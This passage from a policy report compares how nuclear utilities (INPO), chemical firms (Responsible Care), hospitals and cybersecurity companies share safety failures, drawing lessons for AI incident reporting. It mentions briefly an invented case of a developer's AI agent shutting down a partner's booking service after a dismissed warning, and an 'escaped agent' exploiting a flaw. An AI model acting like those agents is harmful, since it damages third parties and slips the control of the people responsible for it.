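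People can fail to act on even well-recorded warnings. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators found that existing data showed thousands of times in the previous few years when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route. In 1974, by contrast, the warning about Dulles had not been shared outside United.

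## Can a newly founded industry body win candour? Nuclear power and chemicals compared

A new industry body can learn a great deal about its members' failures, but the best-known example has done so largely through inspections. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Both groups said they wanted to prevent further harm. INPO's members accepted regular inspections, while Responsible Care relied for years on companies' self-assessments and did not clearly improve their pollution records.

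### A lesson that did not reach Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. Because they found the open valve in time and the reactor was running at low power, it was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that had supplied the reactor urged colleagues to warn its other customers, but the company had not sent them new instructions by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the water, and part of the core melted.

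As with the near miss at Dulles in 1974, the danger at Three Mile Island had been seen beforehand, but nobody made sure that everyone who faced it heard about it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe the industry's poor safety practices before the accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry in 2011, quotes Rees's description of each utility as an "island unto itself". The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident.

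### How INPO finds out about problems

One of INPO's tasks is to spread the kind of warning that failed to spread in 1977. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, INPO's staff examine events at nuclear plants, pick out the significant ones and send the industry a report on any that could happen elsewhere. In June 1989, for example, a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina misplaced a cable while trying to clear an electrical fault. Two pumps lost power and the utility had to shut down the reactor. INPO told the other utilities about it in September.

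Utilities could not easily have kept such events to themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, requires them to report shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical specifications, and it publishes the reports. INPO analyses the events and makes sure the lessons reach the right people, but utilities have already had to disclose many of the facts. A new body for AI developers would have no equivalent supply of compulsory reports to start from.

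INPO does not publish its own analyses, and a federal appeals court later let the NRC keep them confidential as well. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years the NRC had dropped plans for a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In those cases, the public may never have learned that the problem could affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of INPO's warnings.

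INPO learns about less visible problems by visiting nuclear sites. According to the oil spill commission, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 sites every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and discussing its report. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

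These visits make candour less important, because a plant manager who would never volunteer a weakness may still have to explain it to an inspector who has seen it. The visiting staff also take home what they learn. They know that their own plant will have visitors soon, which discourages each utility from using what it sees unfairly.

### Grades, premiums and the regulator

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2011, about 40% of sites got a 1, 40–50% a 2 and 10–15% a 3 or 4. At an annual conference, INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives every site's grade in a private room. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO announced only the sites with a 1. The oil spill commission quotes one chief executive as saying that this got the top level of the whole industry "focused on the poor performer".

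INPO's grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Utilities insure their plants against damage and loss of power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that belongs to the industry. NEIL's staff can look at the grades in INPO's office, and NEIL charges less to insure sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight, and in practice might lose its insurance. No utility had left INPO by the time the oil spill commission reported.

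A mutual insurer also gives each utility a financial reason to care about how the others run their plants, because its members share the cost of accidents. If an accident costs the insurer $1.3 billion and 26 utilities share the cost equally, each pays $50 million, nearly all of them for damage at a plant that belongs to someone else.

INPO is backed by the NRC, which can fine a utility or close its plant. Their division of work partly resolves the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim describe. GAO reported that NRC inspectors based at each utility had to read INPO's evaluations but could not keep them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. The inspectors also had to check that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem INPO had found. A utility could therefore speak fairly freely to INPO without being able to use it to hide a significant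 safety problem from the NRC. INPO itself notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of this system is Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a 12-page history of the case, which John Austin (1988) of Philadelphia Electric forwarded to the NRC.

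INPO's inspectors noticed performance declining at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, 5, and in late 1986 they raised the grade to 4. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after it got the 5, so although the oil spill commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, this cannot have been automatic in the 1980s.

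Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to improve standards in the control room, found operators asleep. Pate's history mentions no visit on which INPO's inspectors did so. The engineers told Philadelphia Electric's managers, saw no improvement and went to the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the information to 24 March 1987 and the order to shut down to 31 March. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. But *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a paper by the NRC's executive director, also traces it to the information received that month. INPO had correctly judged that the plant was badly run, but whistleblowers revealed the worst of it.

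The company kept withholding information after the shutdown. In May it told INPO that nearly all control room operators had allegedly been inattentive or asleep at some time, but in December it refused INPO's request to see the records of the internal investigation. Pate told the chief operating officer that, as a safety organisation, INPO had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts", and the company then agreed. INPO's reviewer found a stack of interview records seven inches high, with no summary. According to the interviews, everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and another time only one person was there while the reactors were running. Pate concluded that things had been worse than the company had told INPO.

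Austin replied that the letter raised no substantive new issues, and he accepted that management was responsible. When two accounts of a consultant's advice conflicted, Pate attributed the conflict to senior managers' "inability or refusal to face up to" problems in their own organisation, and did not accuse them of lying. People who do not admit a failure to themselves cannot report it candidly to others, even if they sincerely want to prevent accidents.

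INPO then used its other means of pressure. Pate asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, to the utilities that co-owned the plant and to the NRC's chairman. The letter did not stay confidential for long. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania cited INPO's findings when it asked the NRC for public hearings, and complained that the incidents the company had already admitted were not the worst. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, one reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December.

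Peach Bottom is poor evidence that membership makes companies candid, although it established INPO's reputation. Philadelphia Electric shared INPO's declared purpose and had received its inspectors for years, yet it disclosed the full story only under pressure. The case also shows that a new body may need years to become powerful, since INPO was about eight years old when it helped force out the company's leaders.

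### What was new about INPO?

INPO was a new organisation, but many of the people who ran it had served in the Navy. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. James Ellis, a later leader, was a retired admiral. Jeff Place of INPO began his career as an enlisted mechanic on the Navy's nuclear submarines, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Navy veterans also took jobs at the utilities. ANS's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* describes a manager at Three Mile Island's owner who, after the accident, wrote about safety in terms taken from Admiral Hyman Rickover, the founder of the nuclear navy. Philadelphia Electric put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of Peach Bottom after the shutdown.

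A shared career in the Navy could have given INPO's staff and the utilities' managers common expectations about how to treat mistakes. But the evidence is circumstantial, because a person's background does not show which habits they kept. It also matters what the Navy's habits were. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy set up a submarine safety system in 54 days. The oil spill commission describes the attitude this system encouraged as "chronic uneasiness" and "trust, but verify". If INPO's founders brought these norms with them, they were used to checking as much as to admitting mistakes.

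In a talk at Stanford, Ellis, who had an obvious interest in praising INPO, gave five reasons for its success: chief executives' involvement, a focus on nuclear safety "and nothing else", industry support, accountability and independence. Only the second is about INPO's purpose. The other four concern who takes part, who pays attention and what happens to a utility that does badly.

### Where the nuclear model fell short

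The oil spill commission thought INPO appeared to have helped make nuclear plants safer, citing a large fall in emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. But every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC and the insurers also inspected plants throughout the period, and the utilities had many other reasons to be careful after Three Mile Island.

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck open 25 years earlier, found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel head. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure water. Federal prosecutors later charged that people working at the plant had misled the NRC about its condition. By 2002 INPO had existed for more than twenty years and had all its main tools, including visits, grades and a link to insurance, but these had not stopped a member from letting a dangerous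 problem grow. The NRC, as the regulator behind INPO, had not obtained an honest account of the problem in time.

At Peach Bottom, too, informants revealed a later problem. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC received allegations in March 2007 that contract security guards there routinely slept on duty and that managers knew. The Union has sometimes accused INPO of not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has questioned how impartial it can be when the industry funds it. The two failures show that even a strong body needs other ways to hear from staff. INPO may still have been useful, since nobody can count the failures it prevented.

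The industry's worldwide body developed more slowly. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) dates from after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Operators founded it in 1989, and at first plants could choose whether to accept peer visits. WANO's members shared INPO's purpose and used similar technology, and Chernobyl had damaged all their reputations. But they answered to different national regulators, and no single insurer could press them all to comply. This fits the view that INPO depended on the institutions around it, though language, politics and the Cold War would also have slowed WANO.

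### Responsible Care

The chemical industry started a programme, Responsible Care, instead of a new organisation. The programme began in Canada in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989. The association was a trade body founded in 1872 to protect companies from harmful regulation. Its members had therefore worked together for much longer than the nuclear utilities had, but mostly to defend themselves.

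*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes specified what companies had to set up, but not the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to work towards reducing waste but could set its own target. Each year, it assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but had never done so for failing to follow the codes.

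King and Lenox wanted to know whether companies in the programme cleaned up faster than others. They used the reports of toxic emissions that US facilities must send to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990, and membership had grown to 160 by 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
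2. They estimated what a facility of a given size in a given sector would normally emit each year, and measured how far each one was above or below that level.
3. They combined these scores into one for each firm, giving more weight to larger facilities.
4. They tested whether members' scores improved more over the following year than non-members' did, allowing for such things as a firm's size and how dirty it was to begin with.

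This measures progress relative to similar facilities. Suppose a plant cuts its emissions from 120 to 110 while the normal level for such plants falls from 100 to 85. The plant has become cleaner, but its score gets worse because it has gone from 20 above normal to 25 above normal.

In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it can only detect an effect in firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Neither test showed that the programme helped. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members sped up their improvement while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies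 outside it.

The study measures pollution, so it provides little direct evidence about candour. Its data also come from the companies' own reports. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more accurately, so some of their apparently poor performance may reflect honest reporting.

### Why poor performers join

Firms in the programme tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But they also polluted more than similar firms when the programme began. Economists call this adverse selection, where an arrangement attracts the least desirable members because outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones.

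Suppose, for example, that five companies emit 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of pollution, and that the public judges members of a scheme by their average and everyone else by their own record. If all five join, the public judges each as if it emitted 6. The companies that emit 2 and 4 would look better outside the scheme, so they leave, which raises the average to 8. The company that emits 6 then leaves for the same reason, followed by the company that emits 8, and only the worst polluter remains.

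King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving Responsible Care or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990. Large companies presumably stayed because membership of the trade association brought other benefits and they cared about the industry's reputation. But a company could still join and then do little, knowing that outsiders would see the same badge on every member. This problem, moral hazard, is probably the more serious one for frontier AI developers. There are so few of them that a scheme's organisers would want them all as members, but the organisers would still have to find out whether they were really reporting.

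Other researchers had similar doubts. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, added free riding to the problems of adverse selection and moral hazard, since the whole industry bears much of the harm when self-regulation fails.

The industry later added compulsory requirements to the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Nick Basta called the later compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable" for an initiative that may have begun as a defence against regulation. According to a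 government report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. These changes brought Responsible Care closer to INPO, which suggests that its leaders had come to doubt that a shared aim and gentle pressure were enough.

### Which differences mattered?

The table compares INPO once it was well established with Responsible Care in the period that King and Lenox studied.

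| | INPO | Responsible Care, 1989–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safe and reliable nuclear plants | Better safety and environmental performance, and a better public image |
| Organisation | New and separate from the industry's lobbyists | Part of a trade association founded in 1872 |
| Shared fate | Reputation, a joint insurer and one regulator | Mainly reputation |
| Imported norms | Probably from the nuclear navy | No obvious source |
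| Inspection | By outside teams, about every two years | Annual self-assessment |
| Sanction | Grades shown to peers, higher premiums, notice to the NRC | Peer pressure; expulsion possible but unused |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC, with power to close plants | Environmental regulators, who did not enforce the codes |

Companies in both industries suffered for each other's accidents, which is probably why both industries acted. The accident at Three Mile Island kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than thirty years, although the reactor belonged to one company. In the chemical industry's own polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. But because both industries had this shared fate, it cannot alone explain why the two schemes turned out so differently.

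Shared purpose may have been stronger in nuclear power than in chemicals. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so they had little to gain from each other's accidents, whereas a chemical company could win customers from a disgraced rival. King and Lenox also argue that chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing how people see the problem without solving it. By contrast, publicity cannot restore the fish in a shared lake.

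The incentive to report also depends on the number of companies. Suppose that reporting a near miss costs a company $1 million, and that it would lose $500 million if any of its peers had a serious accident. If the report lowers each peer's chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points, it saves the company $1.25 million on average when it has 25 peers, but only $250,000 when it has five. On these figures, reporting is worth the cost only in the larger industry. A handful of AI developers would need to learn more from each report, or suffer more from each other's accidents, to have the same incentive.

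Inspection and sanctions most plausibly explain the difference, because they deal directly with members who join and then do little. King and Lenox reach the same view, and suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". The two also depend on each other. Philadelphia Electric let INPO see its records only after Pate insisted, and he had an insurer and a regulator to turn to. A body with neither might have accepted the refusal.

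Two cases cannot settle the matter, however, because the industries differ on nearly every line of the table and almost any of those differences could explain the result. The outcomes are not comparable either, since one record covers reactor safety and the other toxic emissions, and neither measures how candid companies were. Changes within one industry would be better evidence. Responsible Care's declared purpose, for instance, stayed the same when outside checks were introduced, though public pressure and security rules were changing at the same time.

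The oil spill commission wanted oil companies to create their own version of INPO, but warned against copying it exactly. Nuclear utilities ran a small number of fixed sites with a few known designs. Oil companies had more varied technology and more trade secrets, and they feared antitrust claims if they cooperated on safety. Michael Bromwich, who then regulated offshore drilling, expected trouble if inspections could reveal technical information that companies wanted to keep from one another. AI developers are more like the oil companies in this respect. OpenAI and Anthropic have let METR's staff examine their records, but letting in a competitor's engineers, as nuclear utilities routinely do, would be much harder.

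## What does legal protection add? Evidence from hospitals and cybersecurity

Legal protection makes it less risky to admit a mistake, but on its own it has not made hospitals or companies candid. American hospitals can send accounts of medical errors to outside safety bodies without having to give patients' lawyers a copy, and American companies can warn one another about cyberattacks without risking a lawsuit over the warning. Yet government auditors who studied patients treated in 2018 found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm, often because staff did not regard it as something to report.

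### Four fears and four protections

A company may hesitate to report because of several fears, and a law can address one without addressing the others.

| Protection | Fear it removes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege in court | An opponent in a lawsuit will get hold of the report and use it as evidence | The opponent can sue and prove the case in other ways |
| Exemption from public-records requests | A journalist, campaigner or rival will ask the government for its copy | A court may order the company to hand over its own copy |
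| Bar on use by regulators | An authority will use the report to punish the company | The authority can investigate the same event from other sources |
| Immunity from suit | Someone will sue over the report or, if the immunity is broader, over the event itself | Customers and investors can still react badly |

In the invented example, a developer's agent shut down a partner's booking service, and the developer's long message to peers mentioned an earlier warning that it had dismissed as a fluke. With privilege, the partner could sue over the outage but could not use the message to prove that the developer had been warned. An exemption from public-records requests would stop the partner from getting the message from a government office, but not from the developer. A bar on regulatory use would stop an authority from fining the developer based on the message. Immunity for sharing would block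 a claim that the message had revealed the partner's secrets, but the partner could still sue for four hours of lost bookings.

None of these protections would keep a customer from leaving after reading the message. They also differ from the FAA's waiver for pilots, which can spare a pilot a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else.

### How hospitals report errors

In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. It recommended that Congress protect the information hospitals collect to learn from errors. Congress did so in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which makes this information privileged, exempts it from public-records requests, and keeps most of it from regulators and licensing boards. The Act does not stop injured patients from suing.

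The act created patient safety organisations, outside bodies that collect hospitals' reports, look for patterns and send back advice. Health insurers cannot run one. The act protects "patient safety work product", mainly reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for such an organisation and sends to it. It does not protect medical records, bills or other original records.

Suppose that a nurse sets an infusion pump wrongly and a patient receives ten times the intended dose. The report would go through these steps:

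1. The nurse writes the dose and the patient's reaction in the medical record, which the patient can obtain.
2. In the hospital's safety system, the nurse explains how the mistake happened and adds that two colleagues nearly made the same one last month.
3. The hospital's safety team works out the causes and sends its analysis, with the nurse's account, to the patient safety organisation.
4. The organisation compares the case with others and may warn all its hospitals that the pump's screen is confusing, without saying where the error happened.
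5. It may also send data without names to a national network of databases.

The nurse's account and the team's analysis would normally be privileged, but a judge can release them in a criminal case if they contain important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. The act also forbids the hospital from punishing the nurse for reporting in good faith, and it originally set a fine of up to $10,000 for anyone who knowingly or recklessly broke confidentiality. The act therefore addresses the nurse's fears as well as the hospital's, whereas legal protection for companies often doesn't address their employees' fears.

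### How courts narrowed the privilege

State laws also require hospitals to record or report certain errors, and the 2005 act leaves those duties in place. The same account of an error may therefore fall under both a state requirement and the act's privilege. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who had died after spinal surgery asked for the report that a surgical nurse had entered in the hospital's safety system. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover information that state rules required the hospital to record, even if the hospital kept it inside the protected system. It told the trial judge to read the report in private and separate that information from the privileged material.

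In 2004, Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman with a severe neurological injury asked for such records. The hospital withheld reports that it had placed in its safety system and sent to a patient safety organisation, claiming that they were privileged under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not apply because state law required the hospital to keep those records, and that the act did not override patients' right to see them.

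The federal health department took a similar view in 2016 guidance. If a hospital prepares a record to meet an outside obligation, sending a copy to a patient safety organisation does not make the original privileged. This seems fair, because otherwise a hospital could hide any record it was legally required to keep. But a nurse filling in a form can hardly predict how a court will classify each sentence.

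Some later rulings have favoured hospitals. In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the Kentucky court let hospitals that had met their state duties keep the rest of their safety material privileged. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to limit the privilege to documents a hospital had made solely for a patient safety organisation. The scope of the protection still depends partly on the state and the court.

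After a cyberattack, a company's lawyers often hire the investigators in the hope of making the findings privileged. Courts have sometimes rejected this claim, and in 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which drew on interviews with more than sixty people who deal with breaches, found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations and sometimes told them not to write a report at all. Uncertainty about what a privilege covers can therefore leave a company with less to learn from and less to share with its peers.

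### What hospitals still missed

The health department's inspector general has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals notice. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), auditors asked hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured the harm that reviewers found in the records of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The systems had captured about 14% of the events.

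The main obstacle seems to have been that staff did not see events as reportable, rather than that they feared lawsuits. Hospital administrators gave this explanation for about 62% of all the events. In another 25%, they said, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Even if fear of lawyers explained every case in this second group, removing it would have raised the share of events reported only from 14% to about 39%. The share could have risen further, since fear might also make people slow to see an event as reportable. But a nurse who thinks a pressure sore is an ordinary part of a long stay will not report it, however strong the legal privilege.

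The 2012 figure is weak evidence of the act's effect, because the detailed rules under it took effect only in January 2009. The follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), is a better test because it covers harm from October 2018, when the protection had been available for nearly ten years. The share of events captured rose from 14% to about half, but the two audits may not have counted captured events in the same way. Hospitals had also moved to electronic records by then, and Medicare had begun to reduce payments over some kinds of harm. The auditors again found that staff often did not think of the events as harm, or said that such events were not usually recorded. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and changed their practices after even fewer.

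Both audits measured whether an event reached the hospital's own system, which is only the first step towards telling anyone else. In *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), the inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals went further and worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 97% of those found it valuable. Four in five said that its feedback had helped to prevent further events. These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, but they suggest that the act made some useful exchange possible. The national database, which Congress provided for in 2005, did less well. The health department published its first data only in 2019. Patient safety organisations did not have to contribute, and those that did had to put their data in a standard format, which some hospitals found difficult.

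In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) concluded that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommended combining compulsory and voluntary reports from organisations with reports from the public, and having an independent board investigate the most significant cases. The inspector general's findings support their conclusion about missed incidents, but a duty to report would not by itself help staff recognise harm either.

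### What cybersecurity companies share

Cybersecurity has a longer record of exchange between rivals. In 1998, President Clinton's administration encouraged each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies could warn one another about attacks. Banks opened theirs in 1999. The electricity industry's ISAC belongs to the corporation that enforces reliability standards for the grid, so it has rules to stop its staff from passing members' reports to enforcement staff. These rules serve the same purpose as having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect pilots' reports.

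For years, companies worried that sharing information about cyber threats might break antitrust or privacy law. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of a new method of attack, and "defensive measures" against them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies must remove personal information from what they share, and that the shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. Companies also get immunity from antitrust claims and other lawsuits over sharing. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a company that shares a document keeps any privilege or trade secret protection the document already has,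 and federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) also lists limits on regulatory use among the protections.

These conditions leave a large gap. Suppose intruders steal customers' data from a bank through a server it forgot to update. The bank can safely tell other banks which flaw the intruders used and which addresses they came from. But if customers sue because the bank was slow to update the server, the act gives it no defence. The bank will probably share the addresses and keep quiet about the delay. The addresses are still valuable, because other banks can block them, but sharing them meets only part of the test of a candid report.

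The bank is also reporting what an outsider did to it, whereas an AI developer whose agent broke into another company would be reporting what its own system did, perhaps after its staff had missed a warning. The cybersecurity record may therefore make candour look easier than it would be for AI developers.

Immunity did not guarantee even a steady flow of technical warnings. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that automatically passes cyber threat indicators between computers. Its inspector general reported in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2024) that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, although the act was in force throughout. The number fell mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. This shows that sharing can nearly stop for reasons unrelated to liability, but not that companies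 distrusted the immunity. Most of the indicators come from government agencies anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service. An earlier audit had found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

Congress concluded that voluntary sharing was not enough, and in 2022 it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require many companies to report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a substantive change, because the government had decided that it needed compulsory reports to get a more complete picture of attacks. The law also protects companies that report, by keeping the reports themselves out of court and limiting what regulators can do with them. But companies do not have to comply until the government issues a final rule. Bureaucracy Times'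 *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the government missed the October 2025 deadline, and that the rule has been under White House review since 1 October 2026.

### What happened when the protection lapsed?

The 2015 act was due to last ten years, and Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed until 12 November, when a spending law extended them to 30 January 2026. They lapsed again until 3 February, when another spending law extended them to 30 September. On 2 September, a third law extended them to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026).

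It is unclear whether the act covers what companies shared during the gaps. Bureaucracy Times, citing official guidance, treats both gaps as unprotected, whereas Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive. Even if the renewal is retroactive, a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not have known that Congress would later protect it.

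If companies shared mainly because of the immunity, sharing should have dropped when the law first lapsed. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says that lapse appears to have had limited effect. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, told Roll Call a year after the original expiry that he had not seen "too much change". However, he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing or were about to do more.

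This is one man's impression, and the protections were missing for less than seven weeks in total. Companies may have expected Congress to renew them. But Daniel's distinction is plausible and matters for AI. Companies that have exchanged warnings for years have agreements, contacts and some idea of how the others behave, so they can probably keep sharing without legal protection for a few weeks. A newcomer has none of these, and its lawyers have more reason to tell it to wait. Legal protection would then matter most for companies with little history of exchanging warnings, which is roughly the position of AI developers in a new reporting scheme.

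Industry groups see more danger in the act's expiry. Thirty-five of them wrote on 1 November that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" the act provides, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Their members benefit from the immunity, so the groups would probably say this whether or not it changed their members' behaviour. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes their further claim that Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found by AI, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act.

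Contracts can fill some of the gap. An article on Mondaq suggests that if the act expires, companies taking part in Gold Eagle might rely on the terms of participation instead. A contract can require everyone who signs it to keep a warning confidential, but it can't bind a customer who sues or create an exemption from antitrust law. The Comair ruling exposed the same weakness in airlines' promises to their pilots.

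The act has broad support, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked any long renewal that does not also restrict officials from pressing social media companies to limit speech. The House's defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add definitions covering AI. In early December 2026 the act was still in force but due to expire within days. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate's majority leader took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government beyond 11 December and might include the defence bill. Negotiators had not yet settled its text.

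Even a long renewal of the act would leave doubts about how it applies to AI. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by GAO, Congress's audit office, called uncertainty about liability a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. The act does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share, but he wants Congress to update them. A flaw that an escaped agent exploited would fit the present definitions fairly well, but an account of why the developer's staff ignored an alarm probably would not.

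### Why small groups can do without some of the law

A company usually shares more with a few people it knows than with a whole industry, partly because a larger group is more likely to leak. If each recipient of a sensitive report has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 recipients and about 95% with 300. In a smaller group, the sender can also more easily guess who leaked, which makes each member more careful.

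ISACs and similar groups therefore vet new members and often divide them into smaller circles. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders use to limit who may see a message. Red means only the named recipients may see it, and clear means anyone may. A company can therefore send a vague warning to the whole industry and the details to a few people. It is hard to say how much more the smaller circles share, because they rarely publish their exchanges.

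An alternative to legal protection is to remove the sender's name, which some ISACs allow. But in *Anonymity vs. Trust in Cyber-Security Collaboration* (2015), Murdoch and Leaver point out that anonymity makes it safer to contribute but harder for recipients to judge whether to believe the warning. Recipients can't consider the sender's record, and they can't ask questions unless an intermediary passes them on. NASA solves this problem for pilots by checking reports with the people who sent them before removing their names.

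The Cyber Threat Alliance relies on trust between members rather than anonymity. It tells them which member contributed each piece of intelligence but removes the victims' identities. It also requires every member to contribute a minimum amount, to limit free riding. Naming contributors works partly because they are security companies reporting attacks on other people, so they risk little by being named, and a good report may even improve their standing.

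Frontier AI developers are too few for anonymity to protect them much, but their small number also means they could form a trusted circle. However, they would be reporting their own problems, which is less comfortable than reporting somebody else's, as the Alliance does.

### Secrecy from the public

Reports that reach a government agency can become public even if nobody sues. In the United States, anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers confidential commercial information. The leading case on how it applies to voluntary reports concerned the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

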